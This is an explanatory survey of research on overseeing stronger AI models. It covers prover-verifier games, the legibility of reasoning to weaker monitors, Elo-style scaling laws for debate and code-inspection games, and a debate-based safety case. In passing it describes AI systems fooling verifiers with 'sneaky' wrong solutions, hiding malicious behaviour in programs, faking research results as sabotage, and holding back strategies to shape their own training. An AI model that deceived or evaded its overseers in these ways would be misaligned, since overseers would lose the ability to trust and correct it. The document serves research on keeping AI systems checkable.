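Developers can try to make answers easier to check instead of improving the reader. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, first trained a GPT-4-family model on primary-school mathematics problems, rewarding only correctness. Its solutions grew longer and eventually became almost unintelligible, even when the final answers were correct. People with 45 seconds to check each solution became slower and less accurate.

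The researchers then trained two models in alternating rounds:

1. A small verifier learns to score correct solutions above wrong ones.
2. A larger prover writes solutions in one of two roles. The helpful role calls for correct solutions that convince the verifier, and the sneaky role for wrong ones that do.
3. The prover's new solutions join the verifier's training data for the next round.

V' is the verifier's score for a solution minus the average score for attempts at the same problem in the same role. If V' is positive, the prover's reward is V' when the solution fits its role and −V' when it doesn't. If V' is zero or negative, the reward is −1. The helpful prover therefore gets −1 for a correct but unconvincing solution, which can be less than it gets for a wrong one.

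Over successive rounds, the helpful prover solved more problems and people judged its solutions more accurately. By the end, its solutions were as easy to check as the original model's and much more often correct. However, it solved fewer problems than the model trained only for correctness. Kirchner and colleagues call this loss in accuracy a legibility tax. The method worked with verifiers that had been trained with roughly a thousandth to a sixtieth of the prover's computing power. It became unstable with a much smaller verifier, and a verifier as large as the prover did not become harder to fool. Both the prover and the verifier needed problems with known answers, so the experiment did not test whether the method works without them.

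Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026), in *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, measured how useful a strong model's reasoning is to a weaker model. They showed the weaker model the first 2%, 4% and so on of a correct line of reasoning and let it finish the problem. They call its average accuracy across these starting points transfer utility. Their data covered 84,396 pieces of reasoning by 12 open models on mathematics, science and law-school logic questions.

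GPT-OSS-120B was the most accurate of the 12 models, at 81%, but ranked 11th for transfer utility. Kimi-K2-Thinking ranked first for transfer utility with an accuracy of 70%, though its reasoning was long and repetitive. Accuracy and transfer utility were negatively correlated (−0.39). A developer who trains only for correct answers can't assume the reasoning will remain easy to follow.

On mathematics, transfer utility was a good guide to how well small models could detect wrong reasoning. When the researchers planted errors, it had a correlation of 0.90 with the share of a small monitor's objections that were justified. On graduate science questions, the relationship disappeared after they controlled for length, probably because the monitors didn't know enough to tell whether the facts in the reasoning were true.

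For problems that all 12 models had solved, reward-model scores were almost uncorrelated with the transfer utility of individual pieces of reasoning (correlations between −0.09 and 0.02). Training on those scores would therefore do little to encourage solutions that weaker readers can follow. Roytburg and colleagues did not test human readers, and reasoning that helps a reader complete a correct solution may not help one find an error.

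### Planning for a wider gap

Existing experiments can't directly show how oversight will work when the gap between supervisor and model is much larger. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, try to extrapolate by treating oversight as a game. Each player has an Elo rating, as in chess, and the overseer wins with probability

1 / (1 + 10^(D/400)),

where D is the opponent's rating in that game minus the overseer's. Equal ratings give 50%, and D = 400 gives 9%. In their model, a player's rating stays flat until it is capable enough to play, rises in a straight line with general ability, and levels off once it has mastered the game. What matters is which side gains more from extra ability. In their debate game on general-knowledge questions, better judges did better while better debaters gained no advantage. When models hid malicious behaviour in programs,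 greater ability helped the attacker more than the inspector.

Engels and colleagues also consider overseeing a much stronger model through a chain of intermediate ones. Suppose both sides' ratings rise point for point with general ability, and an overseer has a 600-point advantage over an equally able opponent. If it directly oversees a model 1,000 points more able, it succeeds 9% of the time. With five steps of 200 points, each step succeeds 91% of the time and all five succeed 62% of the time. Without the initial advantage, the chain lowers the chance of success from 0.3% to less than 0.1%.

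For a 400-point gap in general ability, the estimated success rates are 51.7% for debate, hardly better than a coin toss, and 9% to 14% for three other games, even with the best number of oversight steps. These numbers are best read as illustrations because the games were simple, the models were prompted to deceive, and the estimates depend on the assumption that each successfully overseen model becomes a trustworthy overseer. The measure of general ability came from Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the answers they prefer. Wen and colleagues used preferences from the same site to train a model that misled people more often.

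*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) instead outlines a safety case, which is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The system is an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage that research, for example by faking results. The developer trains the agent through debate and lets it work in an isolated data centre. The argument has four premises.

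| Premise | Evidence it would need |
|---|---|
| Training has taught the models to play the debate game well | Signs that training has converged and that neither model is avoiding strategies that would earn more reward |
| Models that play well give correct answers in all but a small share of cases | A proof that the protocol defeats obfuscated arguments, and tests showing that human judges have few systematic errors |
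| The error rate stays low in use | Frequent retraining on debates about the agent's current work |
| The remaining errors can't cause unacceptable harm | An analysis of how many bad actions sabotage would take, compared with how many the error rate allows |

Buhl and colleagues say the argument is not strong with current techniques. The first premise is in doubt because nobody knows how to guarantee that a model isn't deliberately avoiding a good strategy to keep training from reinforcing it. The second could fail if a debater uses a word in different senses in different sub-claims, so that each looks true but the debater's whole argument fails. Judges may also share a bias, such as trusting a model's answer more after researching it, which Recchia and colleagues observed.

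The fourth premise also requires more than a low average rate of bad decisions. If the agent makes 1,000 decisions in each of 100 runs and 1% of them are bad, there could be ten bad decisions in every run or 1,000 in a single run. If sabotage takes 50 bad decisions in one run, only the first pattern is safe. Ruling out the second requires evidence that bad decisions don't cluster, which a random sample of individual decisions doesn't provide.

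*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) criticises research on alignment safety cases in general for departing from established practice in safety-critical industries. Those industries use safety cases to find and reduce hazards throughout a system's life, while many AI safety cases serve to justify a finished system at deployment. Buhl and colleagues' third premise partly answers this objection because it requires retraining during use, but a developer would still have to identify the hazards before choosing how to train the agent.

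Human checks could support some of these premises, such as the judges' accuracy on questions with known answers. They can't replace the theory when the acceptable error rate is very low. If safety required fewer than one bad decision in 10,000, experts would have to check about 30,000 decisions by each new version of the agent and find no bad ones, without overlooking any.
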